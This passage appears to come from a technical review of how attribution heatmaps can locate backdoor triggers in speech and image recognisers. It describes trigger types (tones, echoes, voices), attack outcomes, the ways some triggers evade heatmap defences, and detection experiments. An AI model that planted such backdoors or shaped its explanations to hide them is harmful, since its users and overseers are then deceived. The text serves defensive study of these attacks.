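For intents, the word-removal results are better evidence. They largely agreed across networks on which words mattered, so the networks probably relied on the same words. If so, the lower agreement between word-averaged maps of the same commands must come mostly from the attribution methods. For gender and identity, no method gave consistently high agreement, so the results don't show whether the methods were unreliable or the networks used different cues.

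An investigator with one suspect recogniser usually cannot retrain it nine times. An easier check is to remake the map for slightly altered copies of the recording, such as a quieter one. If the transcript stays the same but the map changes a lot, the map is not reliable enough for deciding which part of the recording to remove.

### Sounds with known positions

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, tested LIME on speech from the TIMIT corpus, in which experts had marked the phoneme boundaries by hand. The recogniser, built with the Kaldi toolkit, outputs phonemes instead of words. For each phoneme, LIME silenced random segments of the recording and ranked the segments by their effect on that phoneme. Wu and colleagues then checked whether the phoneme's true segment was near the top of the ranking.

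They compared ordinary LIME with two versions of their own. LIME-WS silences only segments within a window that moves along the recording. LIME-TS does the same but divides the audio into equal 70-millisecond pieces, so it doesn't need segment boundaries marked by experts.

| Method | True segment ranked first (%) | In the top three (%) | In the top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 40 | 62 | 67 |
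| LIME-WS | 49 | 76 | 83 |
| LIME-TS | 86 | 96 | 97 |
| Random ranking of the equal pieces | 3 | 12 | 16 |

This is a strong result for such a simple method, though it comes from one sentence spoken by 630 people. The scoring also helped LIME-TS. Nearly 40% of the phonemes overlapped more than one of the equal pieces, and finding any of those pieces counted as a success. Wu and colleagues believe this is why LIME-TS did better than LIME-WS.

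The test shows whether a map marks where a phoneme occurs. This is a reasonable substitute for faithfulness when each output depends mostly on the sound at one moment. Bolaños and colleagues got a similar result with a network that detects the word "little". Every method they tried almost always ranked segments inside the word above segments outside it, probably because the other words were of little use to the network.

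Wu and colleagues say the approach does not extend easily to full sentences, because a language model and distant parts of the sentence can also influence a word. Nobody has a list of the sounds that produced each word. In the French example, a map that credited *les* for the plural *livres* would be correct but fail the test.

### Planted triggers as known answers

Someone who plants a backdoor in a model knows that the trigger causes the attacker's output, so an attribution map can be checked against the trigger. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) used 36 backdoored image networks in this way. Half had a grey square as the trigger and one target class. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own trigger, which differed in texture, colour or shape.

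Lin and colleagues used seven methods to make heatmaps for 100 test images and drew a box around the most salient region of each map. They measured the box's overlap with the trigger by intersection over union. They also replaced the pixels inside the box with those of the original photograph and counted how often the network then predicted the correct class. The table shows averages of their published results for the networks with one target class.

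| Network | Method | Overlap with trigger | Correct class restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.45 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.44 | 85 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 39 |
| VGG-16 | Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 72 |
| VGG-16 | LIME | 0.44 | 81 |
| AlexNet | Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 52 |
| AlexNet | Guided Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 62 |
| AlexNet | LIME | 0.42 | 79 |

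Over all 36 networks, Grad-CAM's overlap was on average 39% lower than guided backpropagation's and Guided Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM did much better on ResNet-50, which ends in the layers CAM requires, than on VGG-16 and AlexNet, which end in several fully connected layers. This is the expected result if averaging the gradients causes much of the shortfall, although the networks also differ in other ways.

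The rate of restored images overstates the accuracy of coarse maps, because a box around the entire image would always restore the original photograph. When the trigger was the smallest square in the corner of the image, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 restored every image but had an overlap of only 0.16, because its box covered the trigger and a large area around it.

Guided Grad-CAM's good overlap also calls for caution because the method failed the randomisation check. A method that tends to mark sharp edges will mark a square stuck on a photograph whether or not the network relies on it. Making the same maps for a network without the backdoor would show how much of the overlap comes from the edges.

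Yang and colleagues' benchmark, BackX, does not use the box. It ranks the pixels of a triggered image by attribution, then replaces a growing share of them, highest-ranked first, with the same pixels from the clean image. If the map is right, the attack stops working after few replacements. Every pixel comes from either the clean or the triggered image, so the mixture stays closer to the training data than an image with blank patches.

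One study tested nine attribution methods on networks triggered by a visible watermark and on others triggered by invisible patterns that differed from image to image. With the watermark, Grad-CAM generally did worse than methods that compute gradients at the input, and clearly worse than Guided Grad-CAM. With the invisible triggers, Grad-CAM was competitive.

In BackX, Grad-CAM also tended to do better when it explained the probability of the attacker's class instead of the raw score, though the difference shrank as the number of classes grew. Cai's formula suggests this is because a map for the probability shows what favours a class over the other classes.

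BackX leaves out LIME and other perturbation methods because Yang and colleagues consider them unreliable and slow. It therefore cannot confirm one of Lin and colleagues' main findings, that LIME restored the correct class most often in 22 of the 36 networks.

A planted trigger makes the correct attribution fully known only if the model relies on the trigger alone. Yang and colleagues criticise the earlier benchmark for not ensuring this. In their own benchmark, they check that the attack succeeds in up to 100% of cases and that the network remains accurate on clean images. They also place the trigger, a watermark, over many different images, so that the network is less likely to combine it with anything else.

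These checks show that the trigger is enough to produce the attacker's class, but not that the network uses all of it. Lin and colleagues restored most of the trigger area and found that a few remaining trigger pixels could still produce the attacker's class. If a network uses only one corner of a square trigger, a map that marks only that corner is faithful but gets a low overlap score.

The rest of the input can also contribute to the score. Suppose a clip of "on" contains a tone that adds 6 to the score for "off", and the opening vowel, which the two words share, adds 1. A correct map would attribute some of the score to the vowel, but a benchmark that counts everything outside the tone as an error would penalise the map.

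### The nearest equivalents in audio

Searches of arXiv found no benchmark that tests attribution methods on backdoored audio models, although one may exist elsewhere. In the closest experiment, Bolaños and colleagues added coughs to the "happy" recordings in a collection of emotional speech. When a classifier was trained on these recordings, its score for separating "happy" from the other emotions rose from 0.761 to 0.943 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so it had evidently learned to use the coughs.

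Bolaños and colleagues explained the audio model's answers by masking random stretches of audio and fitting a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to the effects. This method located the coughs with a score of 0.92 on the same kind of scale. They did not test Grad-CAM.

They also mapped one of the recordings using a classifier trained on the original speech. That map was brightest at the word "great" and gave the cough only a little importance. The contrast suggests that the method was not simply marking any loud or unusual sound. But the coughs are an imperfect known answer, since a classifier could still use the emotional speech around them.

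The benchmark of Bolaños and colleagues scores maps only over time, so it would not suit a trigger that lasts the whole recording, like the noise Vielhaben and colleagues added to every "zero". An audio benchmark should therefore record both the time and the frequency range of each trigger.

BackX's replacement step should transfer easily to spectrograms. The experimenter would keep a clean copy of each triggered recording, replace the triggered cells with clean ones in the order of the map's ranking, and note when the output matches the spoken words again. Koffas and colleagues' tone backdoor would be a good first case, because the tone works on its own. With a transcription model, the experimenter should regenerate the whole transcript after each replacement, so that the decoder doesn't continue the attacker's phrase.

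## Which backdoor triggers a heatmap can show

A heatmap scores each part of a recording, so it can expose a trigger only if the trigger occupies some parts and not others. A tone played over the word "on" lies in a narrow band of frequencies, so a box could enclose it. Some triggers change the whole recording slightly, so no box would separate them from the speech.

In *Going In Style*, Koffas and colleagues distinguish triggers that are sounds added to a recording from triggers that are properties of the whole recording, such as its pitch. In the first case, the attacker adds a fixed sound *ε* to the speech *x*, which gives *x* + *ε*. In the second, the result is *S*(*x*), where *S* is an operation on the speech itself. *S*(*x*) can still be written as *x* plus a difference, but that difference changes with every recording and occurs wherever the speech does.

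Researchers often assume an added pattern when they define backdoors. For example, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes poisoned images as containing a triggering pattern. But even an added sound need not be compact. A hum that lasts the whole recording can't be localised in time, though it may occupy a narrow frequency band.

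| Trigger | Position in time | Position in frequency | What an accurate map could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short click | One moment | Nearly all frequencies | A thin vertical stripe |
| Short tone | One moment | A narrow band | A small spot |
| Ultrasonic tone | Part or all of the recording | Above the range of hearing | A spot or line far above the speech |
| Tone in scattered pieces | Several moments | A narrow band | Several small spots |
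| Background sound | Part or all of the recording | Often the same bands as speech | Patches in the pauses, and cells shared with speech |
| Audio effect | The whole recording | Most or all frequencies | No separate region |
| Speaker's voice | Wherever the person speaks | The same bands as the words | The speech itself |

### Sounds added to the recording

A click or short tone is the easiest trigger to find, sometimes even without a heatmap. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) includes two spectrograms from a backdoored speech dataset, one with the trigger visible as white noise at the start. A heatmap could add evidence that the model relies on the noise, which is useful because ordinary recordings also contain many clicks and hums that don't affect the output.

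The 21 kHz tone in *Can You Hear It?* should also be easy to find in a heatmap converted back to the spectrum, where it would appear as a thin line, because the converted recordings contain no speech at that frequency. An ordinary heatmap could show only when the tone occurred, because the networks took MFCCs, which have no frequency axis. If the tone lasts for the whole one-second recording, even an accurate map over the MFCC frames could look almost uniform.

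An investigator could also erase this trigger by accident, because converting the recording to the usual 16,000 samples a second removes the tone before anyone makes a heatmap. Koffas and colleagues note that a filter that blocks frequencies above human hearing could disable the attack, so running the model with and without one would be a quick test that requires no heatmap.

A trigger split into scattered pieces is harder to see because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. If a network reduces a one-second recording to six columns, the five pieces of Koffas and colleagues' split tone could each fall in a different column, and the map would look nearly even over time. A finer map could separate the pieces, but it might understate each piece's importance if the others can produce the same output without it.

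*You Are the Trigger* reviews earlier attacks that used background sounds such as birdsong, footsteps and ambient noise as triggers. A sound played during a pause occupies its own heatmap cells, but one played during speech often shares cells with the voice, and a heatmap cannot divide a cell's score between two sounds. Even when the map correctly marks a trigger, such as birdsong outside a window, viewers could easily think the method has made a mistake.

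The trigger in *GhostWord* plays at the same time as a single spoken word, so a heatmap could separate the trigger from the word only if the map has a frequency axis and the two sounds occupy different frequency bands.

### Two attention plots

Searches of arXiv found no study that ran Grad-CAM on a backdoored audio model, although one may exist elsewhere. The closest published evidence is in *Can You Hear It?*, which plots the attention weights of two backdoored recurrent networks for a recording with a 20-millisecond tone in the middle.

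Koffas and colleagues report that one network's attention layer did not recognise the tone, which seems to imply that the other network's did. They conclude that the attention layer makes the network more robust to the attack. The plots use a logarithmic scale, which makes even small weights visible, so a missing peak is fairly good evidence that the layer gave the tone no special weight.

It is much weaker evidence that the tone had no influence. A recurrent network carries information from one moment to another before the attention layer weights the results, so the network could use the tone through a position where the tone did not sound. Attention weights also leave out how strongly each position affects the final answer, which Grad-CAM's gradients are meant to estimate.

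The caption identifies the recording only as "on", which was one of the ordinary words in the ten-word experiments but the attacker's target in the 30-word experiments. If the plots come from the 30-word experiments, the spoken word and the tone supported the same answer, so the network could have given it without using the tone.

Even without these doubts, two plots would be too few to settle the question. Koffas and colleagues trained each configuration 15 times, and maps can differ considerably between training runs. A better experiment would average over many networks and recordings, include the same recordings without the tone, and report whether each network gave the attacker's answer. It would also include a network without the backdoor, since any network may respond somewhat to a tone just because it is unusual.

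### Where in the recording a trigger works

In the same study, Koffas and colleagues make the more promising suggestion that backdoors could be used to explain networks. They moved short tones to different parts of the recording and found that the best position depended on the network. The recurrent network responded best to a continuous tone at the end, while the larger convolutional network responded slightly better to one at the beginning.

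This works because the experimenter knows the tone and its position, as in the benchmarks that use planted triggers. The success rate measures, without a heatmap, how well the network can use a cue at each position. But this method shows how a network learns a new cue, not which sounds the network uses to recognise "on". It also requires training new networks, so it can't explain a suspicious model someone else trained.

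In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) trained keyword classifiers with a short tone at the beginning, middle or end of the recording, then tested them with the tone in each place. In the larger network, the attack worked only if the tone was in the same place as in training. When they replaced some of the final layers with global average pooling, the attack worked in all three places.

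Pooling has this effect because an average ignores order. A channel that responds to the tone might have the values [0 0 4] when the tone is at the end and [4 0 0] when it is at the beginning. The average is 4/3 in both cases. A network without pooling can give each position its own weight. With weights of [0 0 0.6], a tone at the end adds 2.4 to the score, while one at the beginning adds nothing.

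Grad-CAM would not show this difference. It averages the weights to 0.2 and gives the tone a value of 0.8 in either place, although the tone at the beginning has no effect. The pooling study is thus evidence that the averaging problem could arise in real backdoored audio networks. A heatmap method that keeps a separate gradient for each position, such as HiResCAM, would be safer for networks without pooling.

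The study also suggests that an investigator who tests a suspicious sound by copying it into another recording should put it at the same point as in the original. If the sound has no effect at a different point, the network may just not respond to it there.

Pooling doesn't always make position irrelevant. In the smaller network with 30 words, it prevented the attack from working, probably because the network had too little capacity to learn the trigger. With ten words, it made the attack less dependent on position but weaker when the trigger's position stayed the same. Koffas and colleagues say that pooling very rarely produces a backdoor that works at any position. In their image experiments, it hardly helped the trigger work in new positions.

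### Properties of the whole recording

The triggers in *Going In Style* are audio effects such as pitch changes, distortion and echo. They leave no separate object for a heatmap to find, but networks can still learn to recognise them. As a precedent, Koffas and colleagues cite a finding that image networks often rely more on texture than on shape, and so may classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

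Even a correct heatmap can mislead people about such a trigger. Suppose a spectrogram has 4,000 cells, and an audio effect adds 6 to the score for "off", spread evenly over all of them. The vowel adds another 1, spread evenly over 100 cells. Each vowel cell then has an attribution of 0.0115, and every other cell has 0.0015. The vowel looks nearly eight times as bright as the rest, although the effect supplied six-sevenths of the score.

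Adding up the values would reveal more than looking at the brightest spot. The 3,900 cells outside the vowel contribute 5.85 of the total of 7, or 84%. An investigator could compare this share with that in ordinary recordings of the same word, but only if the method produces values that add up to the score. Most plotting software also hides the total by rescaling a map to its brightest point.

Listening may reveal some effects. In a test, 30 listeners correctly identified 95% of the unaltered recordings but between 45% and 89% of the altered ones, depending on the effect, so the most damaging effects were probably easy to hear. But listeners could not tell from the sound alone whether a model had learned to respond to the effect.

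In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted seven triggers in a network that identifies speakers and compared ways of detecting triggered recordings. Their results give indirect evidence on how added sounds differ, as triggers, from properties of the whole recording. None of the detectors makes a heatmap, but two test ideas that matter for heatmaps.

NEO replaces random 100-millisecond stretches of the recording with noise and checks whether the network's answer changes. STRIP mixes the recording with other people's speech and checks whether the network's confidence stays unusually high. The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a triggered recording as more suspicious than a clean one, so 50% is chance.

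| Trigger | NEO (%) | STRIP (%) | STEP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 48.91 | 99.97 | 99.97 |
| Environmental sound | 50.14 | 100.00 | 99.85 |
| High-frequency tone | 47.27 | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| Changed pitch with an added sound | 49.82 | 91.61 | 97.34 |
| Audio effects | 50.17 | 88.42 | 94.96 |
| Emotional tone of voice | 50.16 | 76.56 | 97.65 |
| Room echo | 50.44 | 76.23 | 95.67 |

STRIP's results fit the distinction between a sound added to a recording and a quality of the whole recording. A tone is still present after more speech is mixed in, so the network keeps giving the attacker's answer. A room's echo becomes less distinctive when half of the speech comes from somewhere else.

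NEO's failure is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues explain that masking one short segment cannot remove a trigger that affects the whole recording. This is convincing for echo, emotion and audio effects, but NEO also failed on the three added sounds, possibly because it tried only ten random segments. In a ten-second recording, these would have only about a 10% chance of covering any given moment, so they could easily miss a short sound. A mask guided by a good heatmap might do better, and NEO's results are not evidence against that.

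Wang and colleagues' method, STEP, combines mixing with changes that keep the words intact, such as added noise or a different echo. These changes often disrupt triggers that depend on the recording's exact acoustics. STEP did well on all seven triggers, but it classifies the whole recording and doesn't show where the trigger is. That may be more appropriate for a trigger that has no location.

### A person's voice as the trigger

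A speaker's voice is an even harder case, because the attacker adds nothing to the recording and applies no effect. *You Are the Trigger* reports backdoors that respond to a person's ordinary speech, including speech from recording sessions not used in training. The model's internal vectors contain information about who is speaking that a normal transcript leaves out.

An accurate map for "I AM HACKED" would probably mark the speaker's vowels, since pitch and formants carry much of the information about who is speaking. A map for a correct transcript would mark many of the same sounds. Deleting one vowel would not help much either, because the rest of the recording contains the same voice.

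The backdoor can also change the meaning of a sentence by adding or removing "not". If the model inserts a "not" that nobody said, no sound in the recording matches that word. A map for it might highlight the neighbouring verb, which determines where "not" belongs, and fail to show the voice that caused the change. A contrastive map, which compares "not" with the word that should have come next, would remove the evidence the two words share, but the remaining evidence could still span all of the speech.

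Changing the voice while keeping the words is a better test. In *You Are the Trigger*, voice anonymisation made the backdoor activate less often, as expected if the voice was the trigger. Another option is to join the suspicious recording to a different person's speech, as in the two-speaker test of Grad-CAM. The suspicious voice would then occupy only part of the recording, and a heatmap could in principle highlight it. This might fail if the backdoor needs the same voice throughout, and the method appears to be untested.

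### How image defences use Grad-CAM

Two defences against image backdoors show what a heatmap can do when the trigger is compact. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, use Grad-CAM to find a suspicious region and then test what that region does:

1. Make a heatmap for the predicted class and keep the positions with at least 15% of the maximum value.
2. Make masks for other classes that the network detects in parts of the image, and subtract them, so that less of the ordinary object remains.
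3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how often the network switches to the suspicious class.
4. Repeat this with noise in place of the region's content, to check whether simply covering part of the image confuses the network.
5. Flag the original image if the results differ enough from those for clean images.

The third step matters most because it measures an effect on classification instead of relying on the heatmap's appearance. A trigger often changes the classification of other images, while a small piece of an ordinary object rarely does.

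SentiNet detected 365 of 368 triggered photographs that had fooled a face recognition network. It did worse on a backdoored network for road signs, where it caught 85% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of clean signs. Chou and colleagues think the likely cause was the coarser heatmap, which had 12 by 12 cells instead of 16 by 16. Coarse heatmaps would also be a concern for audio networks that reduce a whole second to a few columns.

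A heatmap can sometimes show several separate regions at once. When an image contained two adversarial patches, SentiNet found both 97.4% of the time. But those patches were large, so the result may not apply to pieces of a tone that last a few milliseconds each.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the suspicious region instead of testing it. It places a plain box over the part of the image where the Grad-CAM map is brightest. A second network then fills the box with plausible content, and the classifier receives the repaired image. Removing the region without this repair can reduce accuracy by up to 10%.

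The triggers included a flower, a sticky note, a flag badge and a facial tattoo. In four sets of images, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to at most 0.25%, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also worked on triggers that covered up to a quarter of the image. It was less effective when the trigger worked only on certain people's faces, reducing the attack success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%.

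### When the trigger is not compact

Chou and colleagues state that their defence covers only attacks confined to a small, continuous region, and Doan and colleagues state that theirs excludes triggers that resemble noise or depend on general features of the image. Their good results therefore apply to something like a click or a short tone, but provide little evidence about an echo or a voice.

*SoK* compares heatmaps for clean and backdoored image networks. In three of the four architectures, the backdoored network's map moved towards the trigger, while the clean network's map stayed where it was. In the fourth, AlexNet, the map spread over the whole image when the trigger was present. AlexNet had also learned the backdoor poorly, so the spread may come from weak learning rather than a fault in the heatmap.

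Other results are less favourable. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (Yue, Liang and colleagues, 2022) reports that SentiNet does not stop a trigger that extends over the whole image. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), Grad-CAM maps look much the same with and without a subtle trigger. Both papers present attacks, so the researchers had an interest in showing that defences fail, but the results are what one would expect from the defences' own assumptions.

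A compact trigger can also escape notice if the map explains too much of the output at once. *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning* (2024) describes a backdoored model that replaces only one object in the caption, such as a dog with a cat. The Grad-CAM map was brighter around the trigger, but it still centred on the dog and looked normal overall. A map for the replaced word alone might have been clearer, as it might for a single changed word in a transcript.

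Whoever controls a model's training can also shape its heatmaps, so an ordinary-looking heatmap from an untrusted model does not show that the model is safe, whichever score or layer is used.

### Removing a trigger from sound

*SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) describes Februus as earlier work, but trains a separate network to decide which spectrogram cells to erase instead of using Grad-CAM. Its results are still useful here because they show what happens when a defence removes the trigger's cells from speech.

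They tested three triggers on convolutional keyword classifiers and on recurrent ones with attention. The table gives the results for a convolutional network that recognises ten spoken commands. (Xin and Lv call the tone ultrasonic, but its frequency is 6 kHz, which most people can hear.)

| Trigger | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Triggered recordings classified correctly after erasing (%) | Clean recordings classified correctly after erasing (%) |
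|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kHz tone | 99.10 | 2.66 | 94.07 | 93.90 |
| Environmental noise | 98.76 | 4.11 | 86.98 | 86.39 |
| Random noise | 99.34 | 2.27 | 61.09 | 60.44 |

Erasing disabled all three triggers, but the network recognised the spoken word much more often after the tone was erased than after the random noise was. The tone occupies few cells, while the noise is spread over many of the cells that contain speech. The same erasing lowered accuracy on clean recordings, initially 97%, by almost the same amount, so most of the remaining errors came from lost speech rather than traces of the trigger.

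A defender would struggle to match these results, because the erasing network learns from triggered recordings paired with clean ones. A heatmap could remove the need for these pairs if it located the trigger well enough. But if the trigger is spread-out noise, even a perfect map would mark cells that also contain the word, and erasing them would damage the word as well as the trigger.

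## How to establish what dominates a backdoored recogniser's output

A heatmap can suggest that a trigger mattered, but showing that the output depended on it takes a change to the recording or the model. The claim that a trigger "dominates" the output also needs a definition. It could mean any of three things:

- Necessity: without the trigger, the output reverts to the spoken words.
- Sufficiency: adding the trigger to other recordings produces the attacker's output there too.
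- Share: the trigger accounts for most of the change in the score that favours the attacker's output over the spoken words.

### Working out the shares

Suppose someone says "on" and a trigger makes the recogniser write "off". The score is the log-odds of "off" over "on", ln(*p*(off)/*p*(on)), so it is positive when "off" is more probable. An investigator who has the speech and the trigger as separate sounds can measure the score for all four combinations, with each sound present or absent. The numbers here are invented.

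| Recording | Log-odds of "off" over "on" | More probable word |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | −1 | "on" |
| Speech alone | −4 | "on" |
| Trigger alone | 5 | "off" |
| Speech and trigger | 6 | "off" |

The trigger is necessary in this recording, because removing it lowers the score from 6 to −4 and the recogniser outputs "on" again. It is sufficient for this speech and for silence. Tests on other people's recordings are needed to establish whether it is sufficient in general.

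Shapley values divide the change in score between the trigger and the speech. Added to silence, the trigger raises the score by 6, from −1 to 5. Added to the speech, it raises the score by 10, from −4 to 6. Its share is the average, 8. The speech lowers the score by 3 when added to silence and raises it by 1 when added to the trigger, so its share is −1. The two shares add up to 7, the total change from silence to the full recording.

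The speech favours "on" by itself but slightly favours "off" when the trigger is present, and the average hides this change. This could happen if the network learned the trigger only in recordings that also contained speech. A heatmap made by deleting parts of the full recording would show the spoken word as weak support for "off", the attacker's word. That is correct for this recording, but a reader could easily conclude that the recogniser had misheard "on".

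The shares are harder to understand as percentages, since the trigger would get 114% and the speech −14%. They also depend on the score for silence. If silence scored 3 instead of −1, the trigger's share would be 6 and the speech's −3, even though the real recording was the same. Whisper writes text for silent clips, so its score for silence may be close to arbitrary. Necessity and sufficiency are therefore better evidence of dominance, and the shares are a useful supplement.

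A trigger can also pass one test and fail another. If the speaker really said "off", the trigger may be sufficient for that word without being necessary. The same is true of each copy of a repeated trigger if one copy is enough. A tone that works only at the end of a recording can be necessary there but insufficient elsewhere. An investigator who claims that a trigger is sufficient should state which recordings, speakers and positions they tried.

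A trigger such as an echo or a voice cannot occur without speech, so the investigator cannot test it alone. They can instead vary the words and the trigger separately, for example by recording "on" and a neutral word, each with and without the echo. The same calculation then works, with the neutral word in place of silence.

### A proposed experiment with known triggers

Nobody appears to have run all these tests on one backdoored transcription model. The following experiment is a proposal assembled from published parts.

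1. Train models in matched pairs, with the same architecture, random seed and clean recordings. Only one model in each pair also gets poisoned recordings. Nine seeds, the number that Shen and colleagues used, would show whether the heatmaps agree across training runs.
2. Give each backdoored model one known trigger. Two triggers should be local, such as a short audible tone and a click, and two should be global, such as a room echo and a particular person's voice. Keep a clean copy of every triggered recording.
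3. Find the first token where the attacker's output departs from the spoken words. Explain the preference for that token over the correct one, given the same earlier text.
4. Make heatmaps with Grad-CAM, with a method that keeps a separate gradient for each position, and with a perturbation method. Do this for both models in the pair.
5. For local triggers, replace the highest-ranked time-frequency cells with those from the clean copy. Repeat this with the same number of randomly chosen cells. For global triggers, remove the echo or swap the voice while keeping the words.
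6. Generate the whole transcript again. Record whether the heatmap located the trigger and, separately, whether the change reversed the output.

Four triggers and nine seeds require 36 backdoored models and nine clean ones, so fine-tuning an existing recogniser would be more realistic than training from scratch. Running the clean models on audio containing the trigger shows whether it also disrupts recognisers that have no backdoor, as a loud click might.

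Location and reversal can disagree for a local trigger:

| Heatmap locates the trigger | Replacing the marked cells reverses the output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The trigger was necessary, and the map found it |
| Yes | No | Part of the trigger remained and was enough |
| No | Yes | The map found a small part of the trigger that the model needed |
| No | No | The map failed, if replacing the whole trigger does reverse the output |

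A global trigger, such as an echo, has no correct location, so an explanation succeeds if removing what it identifies restores the spoken words. A heatmap with one small bright patch would be a warning sign. The patch is misleading if replacing it leaves the attacker's output in place but removing the echo restores the spoken words.

Changes to a whole recording need their own control. Voice conversion software leaves artefacts, which could disrupt a backdoor even if the backdoor didn't depend on the voice. The experimenter should also run the software with the speaker's own voice as the target. If that restores the normal transcript too, the processing may have disrupted the backdoor, rather than the change of voice.

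### When the trigger is unknown

Someone who downloads a suspicious model usually has no clean version of it and can't remove the trigger because they don't know what it is. Several methods go beyond a single heatmap and can be used to answer narrower questions.

| Method | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Output stability | Does this recording contain a trigger? | The model's answers and some clean recordings |
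| Component study | Which part of the model carries the backdoor? | The ability to retrain parts of the model |
| Activation patching | Which internal activations can change the output? | Access to activations and a second recording |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which internal features accompany the output? | Activations from a large collection of audio |
| Neuron gradients | Which neurons might serve the backdoor? | The model's weights and some clean recordings |
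| Training-data influence | Which training recordings produced this output? | The training data and saved versions of the model |

### How stable the answer is

STEP, the detector by Wang and colleagues, tests a suspicious recording using only the model's outputs. It tries 15 mixtures of the recording with other people's speech and 11 changes that preserve the words, and notes which ones change the output. Two anomaly detectors, trained only on clean recordings, score how unusual the patterns from the mixtures and the word-preserving changes are, and STEP combines the scores.

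The two halves resemble tests of sufficiency and necessity. The trigger appears to be enough on its own if the recogniser still produces the attacker's output after mixing. If that output disappears although the words are intact, it seems to have depended on something other than the words.

Each half suits different triggers. In the speaker recognition tests, mixing alone ranked a recording with a sine tone above a clean one 99.84% of the time, but only 56.61% of the time when the trigger was an emotional tone of voice (50% is chance). The word-preserving changes alone scored 89.52% for the sine tone and 94.37% for the emotional voice. An investigator could therefore use which half flags a recording as a hint about whether to look for an added sound or a property of the whole recording.

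STEP missed an average of 4.54% of triggered recordings and wrongly flagged the same percentage of clean ones when its threshold was set to make the two rates equal. This is impressive for a method that uses only labels, but triggers are presumably rare. If one recording in 1,000 contained a trigger, only about 2% of the flagged recordings would be triggered. STEP is therefore better for choosing recordings to examine than for deciding which ones contain a trigger.

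Wang and colleagues also tested keyword classifiers, where the average ranking score was 92.6% for a convolutional network and 91.5% for a recurrent one. For transcription, which they have not tested, they suggest measuring how similar two transcripts are instead of checking whether the label changed. That should work for an attack that replaces the whole sentence but, like the looser test in X-ASR, could miss one that changes a single word. For a single-word attack, it would make more sense to check whether the suspicious word still appears in the transcript.

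### Which component carries the backdoor

*Where Do Backdoors Live?* examined a speech language model with three parts: an audio encoder, a language model, and a connector that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. The trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click. The attacker's target output was "This is a malicious sentence" for transcription and "angry" for emotion recognition. The researchers trained some parts on poisoned recordings and took the others, unchanged, from a clean model.

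| Parts trained on poisoned recordings | Attack success, transcription (%) | Attack success, emotion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2 | 93.7 |
| Encoder only | 95.9 | 90.1 |
| Connector only | 59.0 | 85.3 |
| Language model only | 0.0 | 57.1 |

The encoder is the most likely place for a backdoor in such a model, but a clean encoder doesn't rule one out. The transcription attack still worked 91.0% of the time with a clean encoder when the connector and the language model had both learned from poisoned recordings, so some trace of the click must pass through an encoder that never learned to single it out.

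The researchers also put the poisoned encoder into a model whose other two parts they trained on clean recordings. The transcription attack then failed completely, although the encoder still responded strongly to the click. Its vectors for clean and triggered versions of a recording had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. After passing through the clean connector, the vectors for the two versions were almost identical. Examining only the encoder would therefore not reveal that the trigger no longer affected the transcript.

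This result suggests a test that does not require knowing the trigger. An investigator could keep the encoder, retrain the other parts on clean speech and transcribe the suspicious recording again. If the strange phrase disappears while ordinary transcripts stay the same, it probably came from a backdoor, though retraining might also fix an ordinary error. The test could miss backdoors in other tasks, since the emotion attack still worked 63.5% of the time after the same retraining.

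*Where Do Backdoors Live?* also tried to find the poisoned training recordings by sorting the encoder's vectors into two groups, a common defence for image classifiers. The two groups mostly reflected the speaker's gender. Sorting the vectors into four groups isolated the poisoned recordings, but the researchers found that number by trial and error, and a defender would still have to work out which group was poisoned.

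### Activation patching

Activation patching tests the effect of individual components inside the model. The investigator runs the model on two recordings, copies one component's activations from the second run into the first, and lets the rest of the network run. If the output changes, the copied activations were enough to change it.

In a decoder of brain signals, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) copies activations in one direction to test sufficiency and in the other to test necessity. With a backdoor, copying activations from the triggered run into the clean run tests whether they are sufficient for the attacker's output. Copying clean activations into the triggered run tests whether the activations they replace were necessary. In the invented case, the trigger raises the score for "off" from −4 to 6. If copying one layer's clean activations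 into the triggered run lowers the score to −2, the patch has removed 8 of the 10 points the trigger added.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) ran a transformer that classifies everyday sounds from spectrograms on the sound of a vacuum cleaner and the sound of rain. They then copied the output of the first block's feed-forward module, which processes each position separately, from the vacuum cleaner run into the rain run. The raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. Copying the module's output in the second or third block also changed the answer, but copying it in later blocks did not.

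Cirillo and colleagues conclude that the early modules are causally responsible for the answer. Copying these modules' outputs did change the answer for this pair of recordings, but copying an early module's output at every position is close to swapping the recordings themselves. The result shows that these modules carry information about the sound, but it doesn't show which part of the sound mattered.

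Controls that vary the layer and positions patched help with this problem, because patching more positions is not always a stronger test. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio-language models use tone of voice, reports that patching only the position from which the model produces its answer had almost no effect in the first layer, presumably because information from the audio had not yet reached that position. In a later layer, around the 25th, the same patch shifted the answer in the expected direction. Patching every position in that later layer was less reliable and sometimes shifted the answer the opposite way.

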